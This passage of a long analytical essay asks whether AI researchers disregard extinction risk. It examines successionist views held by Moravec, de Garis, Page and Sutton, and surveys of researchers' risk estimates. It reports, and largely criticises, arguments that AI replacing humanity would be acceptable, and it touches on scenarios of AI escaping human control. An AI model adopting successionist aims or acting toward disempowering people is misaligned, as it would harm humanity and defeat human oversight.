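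Enthusiasts and worried people also share some of the marks of religion. Enthusiasts are more likely to promise immortality, but plenty of worried people expect wonderful things from AI that humans can control. Both groups often think that an age is ending. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project who fears superintelligence, told CNN "It's going to happen" unless people take deliberate steps to stop it. Kurzweil is at least as sure, and he leaves less room for anyone to stop it. Some builders feel an overriding duty to build AI even though they are afraid of it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns for limits on AI, told AP that the heads of the four big American AI companies all preach that AI is "so dangerous and so scary that I have to do it and nobody else".

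Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, argues in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that fear of AI catastrophe can speed up AI development. Visions of catastrophe make AI seem powerful and inevitable, he says, and so persuade some people to make sure that it ends up in the right hands, which they take to be their own. He doesn't estimate how many developers think this way. But if he is right about some of them, they are pressing on because of the danger, and a critic who accused them of ignoring it would have misunderstood them.

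### When religious hope would matter

A researcher who hopes AI will make her immortal has a higher risk threshold, because she expects a larger benefit from success, but this hope doesn't by itself make her insensitive to risk. Suppose she expects AI to give her something worth nine times what she would lose by extinction. Her threshold is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. That is alarmingly high, but she would still stop at 95%, and someone could lower her threshold by showing that the promised benefit is unlikely. If she thinks the benefit is infinite, she will accept any risk short of certain death, as in Pascal's Wager. Her hope might also lead her to underestimate the danger, through motivated reasoning.

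Belief in inevitability gives researchers a different reason to set the risk aside. If Kurzweil's law guarantees that superhuman AI will arrive on schedule, one person's decision to stop working on it changes nothing, so even a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 50% can leave it out of her decision. Many people hold a secular version of this belief, that a competitor will build the system if they don't. They may be right, but they have the same reason to stop weighing the danger as someone who thinks the course of history is predetermined.

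The most useful question for a researcher is therefore what would make her stop. Aaronson's 2% limit is an answer that others can hold him to. A researcher who can't name any level of risk or any discovery that would change her plans fits the harshest version of the charge, even if she has never hoped to live for ever. Kurzweil's "Yes" doesn't show whether he could name anything that would change his.

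## Whether some researchers would accept replacement by machines

A researcher can have a very high risk threshold because she doesn't think human extinction would be much of a loss, even if she doesn't hope for paradise. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. It raises the threshold, as it did for the outsider who came to believe that machines would carry on nine-tenths of what matters. Someone can hold this view without religious feeling and without misjudging the odds.

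Critics who accuse someone of successionism often have evidence of a different attitude. Successionism includes both preferring that machines succeed humans and being indifferent to which of them inherits the future. Suppose a plague would kill every human before anyone had built superhuman AI. A person who prefers machine successors would be appalled, because nobody would be left to build them. He accepts the end of humanity only for the sake of something he thinks better. An indifferent person would also regret the plague, since it would leave neither humans nor machines. A person who wants humans gone, perhaps because of what we do to other animals, would welcome it. Someone who thinks replacement is inevitable has only made a prediction, and may dread it, so that belief isn't a form of successionism.

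"Replacement" is also ambiguous. It could mean that machines take over the important decisions while people live on, or that machines exist in a world without people. Many of the remarks that critics quote are about control, and someone could be relaxed about losing control but horrified by extinction.

### What Moravec, de Garis and Page said

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts alarmed Joy, thought that people pass on two inheritances, their genes and their culture. In *Mind Children* (1988), he describes culture as moving out of human heads and into libraries and computers, though it still depends on living people. But once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job". Humanity's "own artificial progeny" will then have usurped the human race. Moravec insists that this isn't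 oblivion, because the culture will carry on.

Moravec was blunter ten years later. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his summary of the sequel *Robot*, he wrote that robots could quite quickly "displace us from existence". He was "not as alarmed as many" by this because he saw the machines as humanity's children. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". So he preferred machine successors, and also thought intelligent machines were inevitable unless some cataclysm intervened. He didn't want anyone dead, and suggested that people could create "tame" superintelligences to support them in a comfortable retirement, at least for a while.

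Hugo de Garis, who was leading a team in Brussels that hoped to build an artificial brain, reached a similar preference with much more anguish. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) predicted that humanity would split into two camps over "artilects", machines that could be trillions of trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. The Cosmists would want to build them, as a kind of scientific religion. The Terrans would refuse, fearing that the artilects might one day exterminate humanity as a pest, and would eventually try to kill the Cosmists to prevent it. He expected the resulting war to kill billions.

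De Garis says he is both a Cosmist and a Terran, but he ranks the outcomes as a Cosmist would. He considers the end of humanity "less significant than not seeing the birth of the artilects", because one artilect would be worth a trillion trillion trillion people. By that figure, one artilect is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion times as much as everyone now alive, so no probability of extinction could be high enough to deter him. He admits that this sounds monstrous and that, in human terms, it is. In a later interview with the journalist Bruno Bayley, he said it would be "tragic" for humanity to stay at its "puny present level". He also said artilects might wipe people out without meaning to, much as he kills bacteria by walking across a carpet.

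De Garis wrote that a true Cosmist would stay quiet and get on with the work, but he wanted to warn people while they could still choose to stop the artilects. He opposed stopping the research straight away because he expected it to produce three decades of useful products first. So he prefers machine successors but would let humanity refuse them.

Larry Page's views are known publicly only through other people, whose accounts differ. The physicist Max Tegmark gives the best-known account in his book *Life 3.0*. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Tegmark recalled Page arguing at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* add that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to "let the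 best minds win". This sounds like a preference for machine successors, though Page could have meant that people would live alongside them.

Musk's version is harsher. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports his 2026 testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" and called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. If Musk remembers correctly, Page was indifferent to whether humans survived. But Musk was the plaintiff, owned a competing AI company, and was offering the quarrel as the reason he had helped to start OpenAI. The insult has a little more support than the remark about extinction, since it also appears in a Business Insider report quoted in Astral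 Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), though that report may also be based on Musk's account.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton is the most eminent scientist among those who defend succession. He works at the University of Alberta and won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. He helped invent reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that people may one day need to give advanced AI systems autonomy. Turing Post quotes him as saying that enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors, and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

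In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation can decide for all humanity how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

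Two of the steps are open to doubt. Countries that agree on very little have banned biological weapons, so they might also restrict one kind of machine without first agreeing on how to run the world. The most intelligent people don't usually hold the most power, though the gap between a person and a superhuman AI might be wide enough to make that comparison useless. Even if every step is sound, the argument predicts succession without showing that it would be good. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion but still worried about handing so much power so quickly to systems that people don't fully understand.

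Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming replacement by machines. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building one would be a triumph. He also sees AI as a major stage in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and the beginning of life, because intelligent beings would for the first time come from design instead of reproduction. He thinks we can choose to regard them as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Patel replied that Russians fed up with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what change the Bolsheviks had in mind.

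Near the end of the conversation, Sutton said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. That is hard to reconcile with what he told David Price, whose essay on such views appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* the following month. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that it would be OK if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". Hardly anyone would agree to be wiped out, so that change would be imposed. His answer was conditional, though. He prefers machine successors if they would make a better universe, and he thinks they are coming in any case, but he hasn't said that he wants humans gone or that he would be content with just any machines.

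His views also affect what he recommends to governments. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and opposed centralised control based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he made the same case at a conference in Edmonton. Sutton's view of succession removes one of the main reasons for wanting centralised control, though someone can also oppose such control for political reasons, such as distrust of whoever would be in charge.

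### The people in Price's essay and in Sun's conversations

Price called people with such views the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". He was used to meeting optimists who thought AI would be safe and pessimists who wanted to halt it, but these people asked why being replaced by AI would be so bad. He took Page's views from Tegmark's book, but he interviewed Sutton and Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Faggella doesn't believe that humans will always be the centre of all moral value, and he prefers machine successors if they are worthy.

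Price also talked to Lanier, who described what AI researchers say at dinners and parties. Lanier said that some of them regard loyalty to humanity as a "mind virus" and think people should get out of the way. He had also heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes people too committed to the human species. If the people who say such things mean them, they prefer machine successors. But of the believers Price names, only Sutton is a well-known AI scientist. Page is an executive and Faggella is an entrepreneur.

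The headline on Landymore's report about the essay describes industry figures as "secretly hoping" that AI will wipe out humanity, which presents acceptance of extinction as a desire for it. Sutton, for one, said openly that extinction would be acceptable under a certain condition.

The writer Jasmine Sun has looked for such views among people who build AI in San Francisco. On 4 June 2026, she told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that she had asked researchers at the leading companies, one at a time and off the record, to talk about AI for an hour. Most of them had other reasons for building it, mainly the hope of a better world and the belief that somebody would build it anyway.

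Sun did hear what she calls "successionist-lite" views, but in casual conversation. At a conference workshop, a man told her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans, whereas he worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving, so he preferred machine successors, at least as rulers. Another man's remark was closer to indifference. He told her on a walk that he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun calls both men influential in the AI world but doesn't identify them, and neither remark shows that the speaker would accept everyone's death.

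### The argument that replacement would be no loss

The philosophical argument for successionism has three premises.

1. A mind matters as much in silicon as it does in flesh.
2. AI systems could have minds as valuable as human minds, or more valuable.
3. What matters about the future is the total value of the lives in it.

If all three are true, a world of flourishing machines is at least as good as a world of flourishing people, and nothing of value disappears when machines replace people.

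The first premise is hard to reject outright. If intelligent aliens landed on Earth, hardly anyone would think it fine to torture them because they lacked human DNA. Many people who fear AI also accept this premise. It doesn't imply that any particular machine has a mind.

The second premise depends on whether machines can be conscious, which nobody knows. A system might pursue its aims cleverly, resist being switched off and talk movingly about its feelings without feeling anything. If superhuman AI were like that, nothing could go well or badly for anyone in a universe containing only AI. Functionalists, who think that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, expect that the right sort of machine would be conscious. They may be right, but uncertainty alone makes a big difference. The outsider would accept any risk if he were certain that the machines would be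 conscious and their lives worth as much as ours, but his threshold would be about 4% if he thought there was an even chance of this.

Claims that machine minds would be worth more than ours are even weaker. De Garis calculates in *The Artilect War* (2008) that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process information a trillion trillion trillion times as fast as a human brain. He had given the same figure for how many people an artilect would be worth, so he seems to have treated computing speed as a measure of moral value. But a pocket calculator does sums faster than any child, and that doesn't make it worth more than the child.

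The third premise is hard to defend when we consider the people already alive. If someone murdered a family and moved an equally happy one into their house, the total value would be the same before and after, so a count of total value can't show what is wrong with the murders. Even people who would be content for machines to inherit the distant future often say that it would be terrible for everyone now alive to die. They could consistently accept a slow succession in which people live out their lives, choose to have fewer children and gradually leave the world to machines. Moravec's comfortable retirement and Sutton's voluntary change are roughly like this. But the danger that critics accuse researchers of ignoring is that AI will kill people.

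Slow succession would still trouble anyone attached to their own kind. Parents wouldn't swap their daughter for a slightly happier girl, and people who love a language or a way of life don't want something of equal value to replace it. Page's word "speciesist" implies that this attachment is a prejudice like racism. But loyalty to one's family isn't usually a prejudice, though it would be wrong to harm strangers for the family's sake. Wanting humanity to survive doesn't require mistreating any machine, and choosing not to build a machine doesn't wrong it.

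Moravec would answer that the machines are family. Companies train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, so these systems might inherit more of our culture than aliens would. But knowing a culture is different from caring about it. Patel similarly told Sutton that the Nazis were human and that nobody would happily hand the future to a new generation of them.

The machines might also not have good lives. In the usual account of how AI could cause extinction, engineers fail to give a system the aims they intended and then lose control of it. Nobody would have selected that system for its wisdom or its capacity for happiness. It might be conscious and miserable, or it might cover the planet with copies of itself in pursuit of some pointless goal. Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" implies that some successors would be unworthy. A successionist therefore has a strong reason to slow down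 until engineers can tell which kind they are making, since an unworthy successor would waste the future he hopes for. Even if Sutton is right that the most intelligent things will gain power, they might not be good or happy.

### Whether the case for delay assumes that humans matter more

Some defenders of rapid AI development suspect that most supporters of delay assume, without saying so, that the human species matters for its own sake. Supporters of delay usually argue that extinction would prevent an immense number of future lives, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth years of waiting. The defenders reply that this argument works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing intelligent behind, but that after an AI takeover, machines might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy. If the machines' lives count as much as human lives, most of the future's value might survive.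 To maintain that so much is at stake, supporters of delay must either show that the machines' lives would probably be worse than ours or assume that humanity matters for its own sake.

They are right that an argument about future generations needs one of these additions, but the addition may not have to be a prejudice. A supporter of delay can say openly that she values human civilisation and expects our grandchildren to share far more of what she cares about than an AI would. The defenders reply that human values change over the centuries too, and that nobody has shown machine values would be worse. But if nobody knows how good the machines' lives would be, waiting has an advantage, because humanity could still hand over the future later if machines turned out to deserve it, but could not undo its own extinction.

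Delay also has a simpler justification, which doesn't depend on the value of the human species. A 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people, none of whom agreed to the gamble, is a grave objection to proceeding, even if the machines that came afterwards were perfectly happy. Anyone who argues this way has to consider the people who might die waiting for medicines that AI could have discovered.

### How common successionism is

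Price, Lanier and Sun all think that few people hold these views. Price calls the position niche but says its believers include influential people. Lanier says the believers are few but hold "stations of great influence". Sun doesn't think the view is common in the AI companies.

These are impressions, and they could be wrong. A writer may overestimate how many people would accept replacement, because someone who calls humans monkeys is more memorable than a dozen colleagues who want humanity to survive. Writers may also miss some, since an employee who privately hopes that machines will replace us has good reasons not to tell a journalist. It is a little puzzling that Lanier describes a belief few people hold as a staple of conversation. Perhaps a few enthusiasts talk about it a great deal, or many people repeat it without believing it.

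Qureshi suggested to Sun that much of this talk might be posturing or edgy humour. Sun agreed that some of it was exaggerated, but said that people use jokes to express things they can't say outright, and sometimes act on the jokes. She said that a joke about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no share in AI had helped persuade young workers to take jobs at AI companies. But those workers were motivated by money, and people can joke about machines taking over without doing anything to bring it about.

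No known survey has asked AI researchers whether they would accept replacement by machines. AI Impacts asked only how likely extinction or disempowerment was. The closest evidence comes from de Garis, who usually ended his talks by asking for a show of hands on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe us out. He reports results between 40% and 60% in favour. But his audiences weren't a sample of AI researchers, and they had just listened to him. Because he asked only about a risk of extinction, someone who thought extinction unlikely and dreadful could still have voted yes in the hope of ending disease.

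So Miller's "significant minority" of AI researchers who see extinction as a benefit remains a guess, and people who have investigated put the number lower. A small number could still matter because, as Sun points out, very few people decide how the most capable AI develops, so one person's peculiar beliefs can have large effects. She says DeepMind was running out of money in its early days until the investor Luke Nosek backed it because he believed human-level AI was possible, when other investors thought the idea was crazy.

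Page was Google's chief executive when it bought DeepMind in 2014. If Musk's testimony is accurate, one of the most powerful people in AI at the time didn't mind whether humanity survived it. The people who worked for him may not have shared this view, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, had already spoken publicly about the risk of extinction.

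## What researchers say the risk is

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the probability of human extinction or a similar outcome. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

For that survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The addresses belonged to people who had published in 2023 at one of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

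Each respondent answered one of three versions of the question. The broadest version was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer to that version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These answers vary widely. The 49% of respondents who gave less than 10% can't have added more than 4.9 percentage points to the overall mean of 18.2%, so the rest must have averaged more than 26%. A headline saying that AI researchers see a 10% chance of doom leaves out this disagreement.

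The median doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in 2024, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their minds. AI Impacts says that between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question, and in 2024 just over half did. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so part of the change could come from who answered.

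All of these researchers answered before the events that put AI extinction in the news in 2026. The only newer survey of researchers, by the news site Cybernews, questioned only 103 of them in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the 30% could be nine points too high or too low. "Major risk to humanity" could also mean something far milder than extinction.

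### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

Another large survey seems to contradict AI Impacts. A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team's article about the finding, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation), has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

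That answer goes further than the finding, because the question recorded only each researcher's greatest worry. A Californian might put the chance of a ruinous earthquake in her lifetime at 10% and still say that her greatest worry about her house is a leaking roof. If all 4,000 researchers had ranked extinction second, the result would have been 0%.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of AI researchers, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% had similar concerns about dangerous groups getting hold of engineered viruses, authoritarian governments controlling their populations and growing inequality. Fewer, 46%, were this concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, which is close to the classic extinction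 scenario, and few would have named it as their main concern.

The two findings are consistent, but they still need explaining. No plausible estimate of the harm from deepfakes comes near the expected harm from a 10% chance that everyone dies. A researcher who believes the 10% figure and still worries most about deepfakes may have good reasons. She may think extinction is a danger for the next century, or assign most of her 10% to human disempowerment, or take "worry" to mean what bothers her at work. She may also have written down 10% without quite believing it. Or she may believe it but have given it too little thought, in which case it would be fair to say she gives the risk too little weight. Neither survey can distinguish these cases.

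### Experts, forecasters and named researchers

Some experts have given high probabilities for disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 international AI experts, who rated risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings. After three rounds in late 2025, they judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, and the concentration of power.

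IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage, so an expert could expect several such catastrophes without thinking humanity was at risk of extinction. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. When the experts named their top three concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. People who think hard about AI risk don't agree on a main worry either, which makes the 3% in UCL's survey less surprising.

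The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with excellent forecasting records, has asked them about extinction alone. According to IDM, an early tournament by the institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. This is well below the 10% from AI Impacts, but it excludes disempowerment and covers only this century, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

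The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel in April and May 2026. Each group gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The typical expert said 2030, the typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) said 2028, and the typical member of the public said 2037. These are forecasts of AI's abilities, and someone could expect AI to reach this level by 2028 without fearing extinction.

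Forecasts of AI progress bear on how much to trust estimates of the risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. If AI Impacts' respondents also underestimated progress in December 2024, they probably imagined more time to make AI safe than anyone will get, and their estimates of the risk may be too low. But predicting the speed of progress well wouldn't make someone a good judge of extinction risk, because nobody has ever had the chance to predict human extinction correctly and check the prediction.

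Some individual researchers have made stronger claims than those in the surveys. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10%, counting only extinction within the next decade. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that BBC Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about a 10% chance within a decade. He said it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

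Other researchers have given higher figures, but on different conditions. Klainerman lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. He also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take "meaningful" to be 2% or 40%. It makes no sense to average these statements, because they concern different events over different periods. Journalists also have more reason to quote a researcher who says 70% than one who says 0.1%, so named estimates are a poor guide to what most researchers think.

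### How far to trust the surveys

The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about the year every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take another 56 years.

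The questions about extinction produced a smaller inconsistency. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but a group with settled views wouldn't rate the narrower event as more likely.

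AI Impacts replies that it varies the wording to find out how much the wording matters. The 2023 survey had four versions of the question that mentioned outcomes like extinction, and everyone who finished the survey had answered two of them. Each version had a median of 5% or 10%, so the wording could double the median answer, but no version brought it near zero. Half the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up, so the survey did not prompt everyone to think about extinction from the start.

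Critics also point to the low response rate. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate how worried the field is. A defender in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* complained that a critic hadn't said how large this bias might be. Suppose that in 2024, researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. They would then be about 34% of the people invited, instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, which would be a large bias, they would still be about 26%, though the median estimate would be lower.

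AI Impacts tried to limit the bias by paying people to take part, sending many reminders and hiding the topic in its invitations, so that researchers couldn't decide whether to open the survey based on how they felt about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything got to the end, so few people quit when they reached the alarming questions. AI Impacts calculates that if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried, and another 5% of unworried people had skipped the later extinction question, the median would still have been 5%. It also looked up demographic details of people who didn't reply, which can show whether the survey missed a particular group but not how worried those people were.

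A low response rate is normal for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites a review of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003), in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. A survey with a normal response rate can still be inaccurate, but a critic who rejects AI Impacts' results for their low response rate can't then rely on UCL's 3%, because only 4% of the people UCL contacted responded.

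Strong self-selection can greatly raise the median estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI gave a median of about 50% when they answered a version of AI Impacts' question beforehand. They weren't a sample of AI researchers, they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey, and their question added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI's development. Still, if AI Impacts had mostly reached researchers with a special interest in existential risk, a median of 5% would be very surprising.

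AI Impacts thinks its surveys under-represent staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. If these staff are more worried than other researchers, as Samuel Marks said of senior staff, the surveys understate the concern of the people closest to the danger. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. Seventeen also expected companies or governments to keep the best systems for coding and AI research to themselves.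 If they are right, the researchers who fill in surveys will know less and less about what the most capable systems can do.

But 25 hand-picked researchers can't represent the thousands who work at these companies, and calling a risk urgent is different from estimating its probability. Views may also differ between companies. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that people at Anthropic understand them well.

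AI Impacts' 10% also includes disempowerment, and how much that matters depends on how bad disempowerment would be. A respondent might mean a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people survive but lose control for ever. If she thinks losing control would be half as bad as extinction, the two together are as bad as a 5.5% chance of extinction. The outsider who would accept only a 2% risk would still want her to stop. Someone who thinks that people could live very well under machine rule would count the 9% as almost nothing, and would need to know the 1% separately. The survey didn't collect that separate figure, so nobody can say how many respondents expect human deaths on a huge scale.

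Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" because it didn't specify how extinction would happen, or what the AI could do and when. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, answered that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers consider extinction a concern. Both have a point. A researcher who has never studied the subject can report that he finds the danger hard to rule out, but his estimate of 10% is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

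Van Erven's objection also weakens the defence of AI researchers. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought. Someone who learned that she had a 10% chance of a fatal illness would normally think about it a great deal. If researchers believe that their field carries a risk of that size to everyone, many of them have given it remarkably little attention. They may reply that the risk isn't their subject and that their own work is harmless, like designing a statistics language. This is a reasonable answer for many researchers in the field but a poor one for anybody building the most capable systems.

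### What the public thinks

Americans sound more frightened than AI researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey of 1,770 American adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. In the survey, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

But YouGov's respondents chose between phrases, whereas AI Impacts' respondents gave a number. "Somewhat likely" might mean 60% to one person and 10% to another, so we can't tell whether the typical American puts the risk higher than the typical researcher. YouGov also asked about the destruction of humanity without mentioning disempowerment.

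Experts and the public can be compared more directly on the benefits they expect from AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. If experts also expect to gain more themselves, they may accept more risk, and the two groups could disagree about whether to go ahead with AI even if they agreed on the odds of extinction.

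People can also like a technology they fear. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. AI researchers have similarly mixed feelings. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought that machines able to outdo people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. A researcher's enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't prove that she dismisses the danger.

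### From estimates to preferences

In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. They would have little reason to want this if, as a group, they didn't care about the danger. Together with the median estimate of 10%, this result is strong evidence against the claim that AI researchers in general are indifferent to extinction or consider it impossible.

The researchers were much less united about slowing down. AI Impacts asked them what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. Of the respondents, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. Support for a much slower pace had grown, but only from 5% to 9%.

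Researchers may have become more cautious since then. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same survey. This is weak evidence that opinion has changed, because the survey had so few respondents and the question covered only the most advanced systems.

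In the larger survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more but only 34% preferred a slower pace, so at least 17%, or about one in six, must have given 10% or more without wanting to slow down. They weren't necessarily underweighting the risk. Some may believe that a general slowdown would not improve safety, or that faster progress would save enough lives to justify the danger. But others may have reasoned like the researcher who would accept a 20% risk for herself, and forgotten that everyone else would be taking it too.

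## Whether researchers are fair judges of their own work

Survey answers come from the researchers themselves, and critics doubt that people can fairly judge a danger that comes from their own work. A researcher who sincerely puts the risk at 1% might have given a low number whatever the evidence.

### The wish to think well of one's work

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023) describes how it may have affected Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but didn't take in what it meant for his own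 career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, so he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within months he had changed his mind, and by August 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio says most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. It hurts to think the work might be terribly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told Time that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

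Another, more innocent explanation is that he thought the danger was remote and changed his mind, as a good scientist should, when a machine he hadn't expected proved him wrong. But he also says that before 2023 it never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code shouldn't be in everyone's hands. That is strange for someone who had read Russell's book and was helping to write ethical guidelines for AI, and wishful thinking would explain it. Still, people who have changed their minds often exaggerate how obvious the truth was, and one man's memories can't show how thousands of other researchers think.

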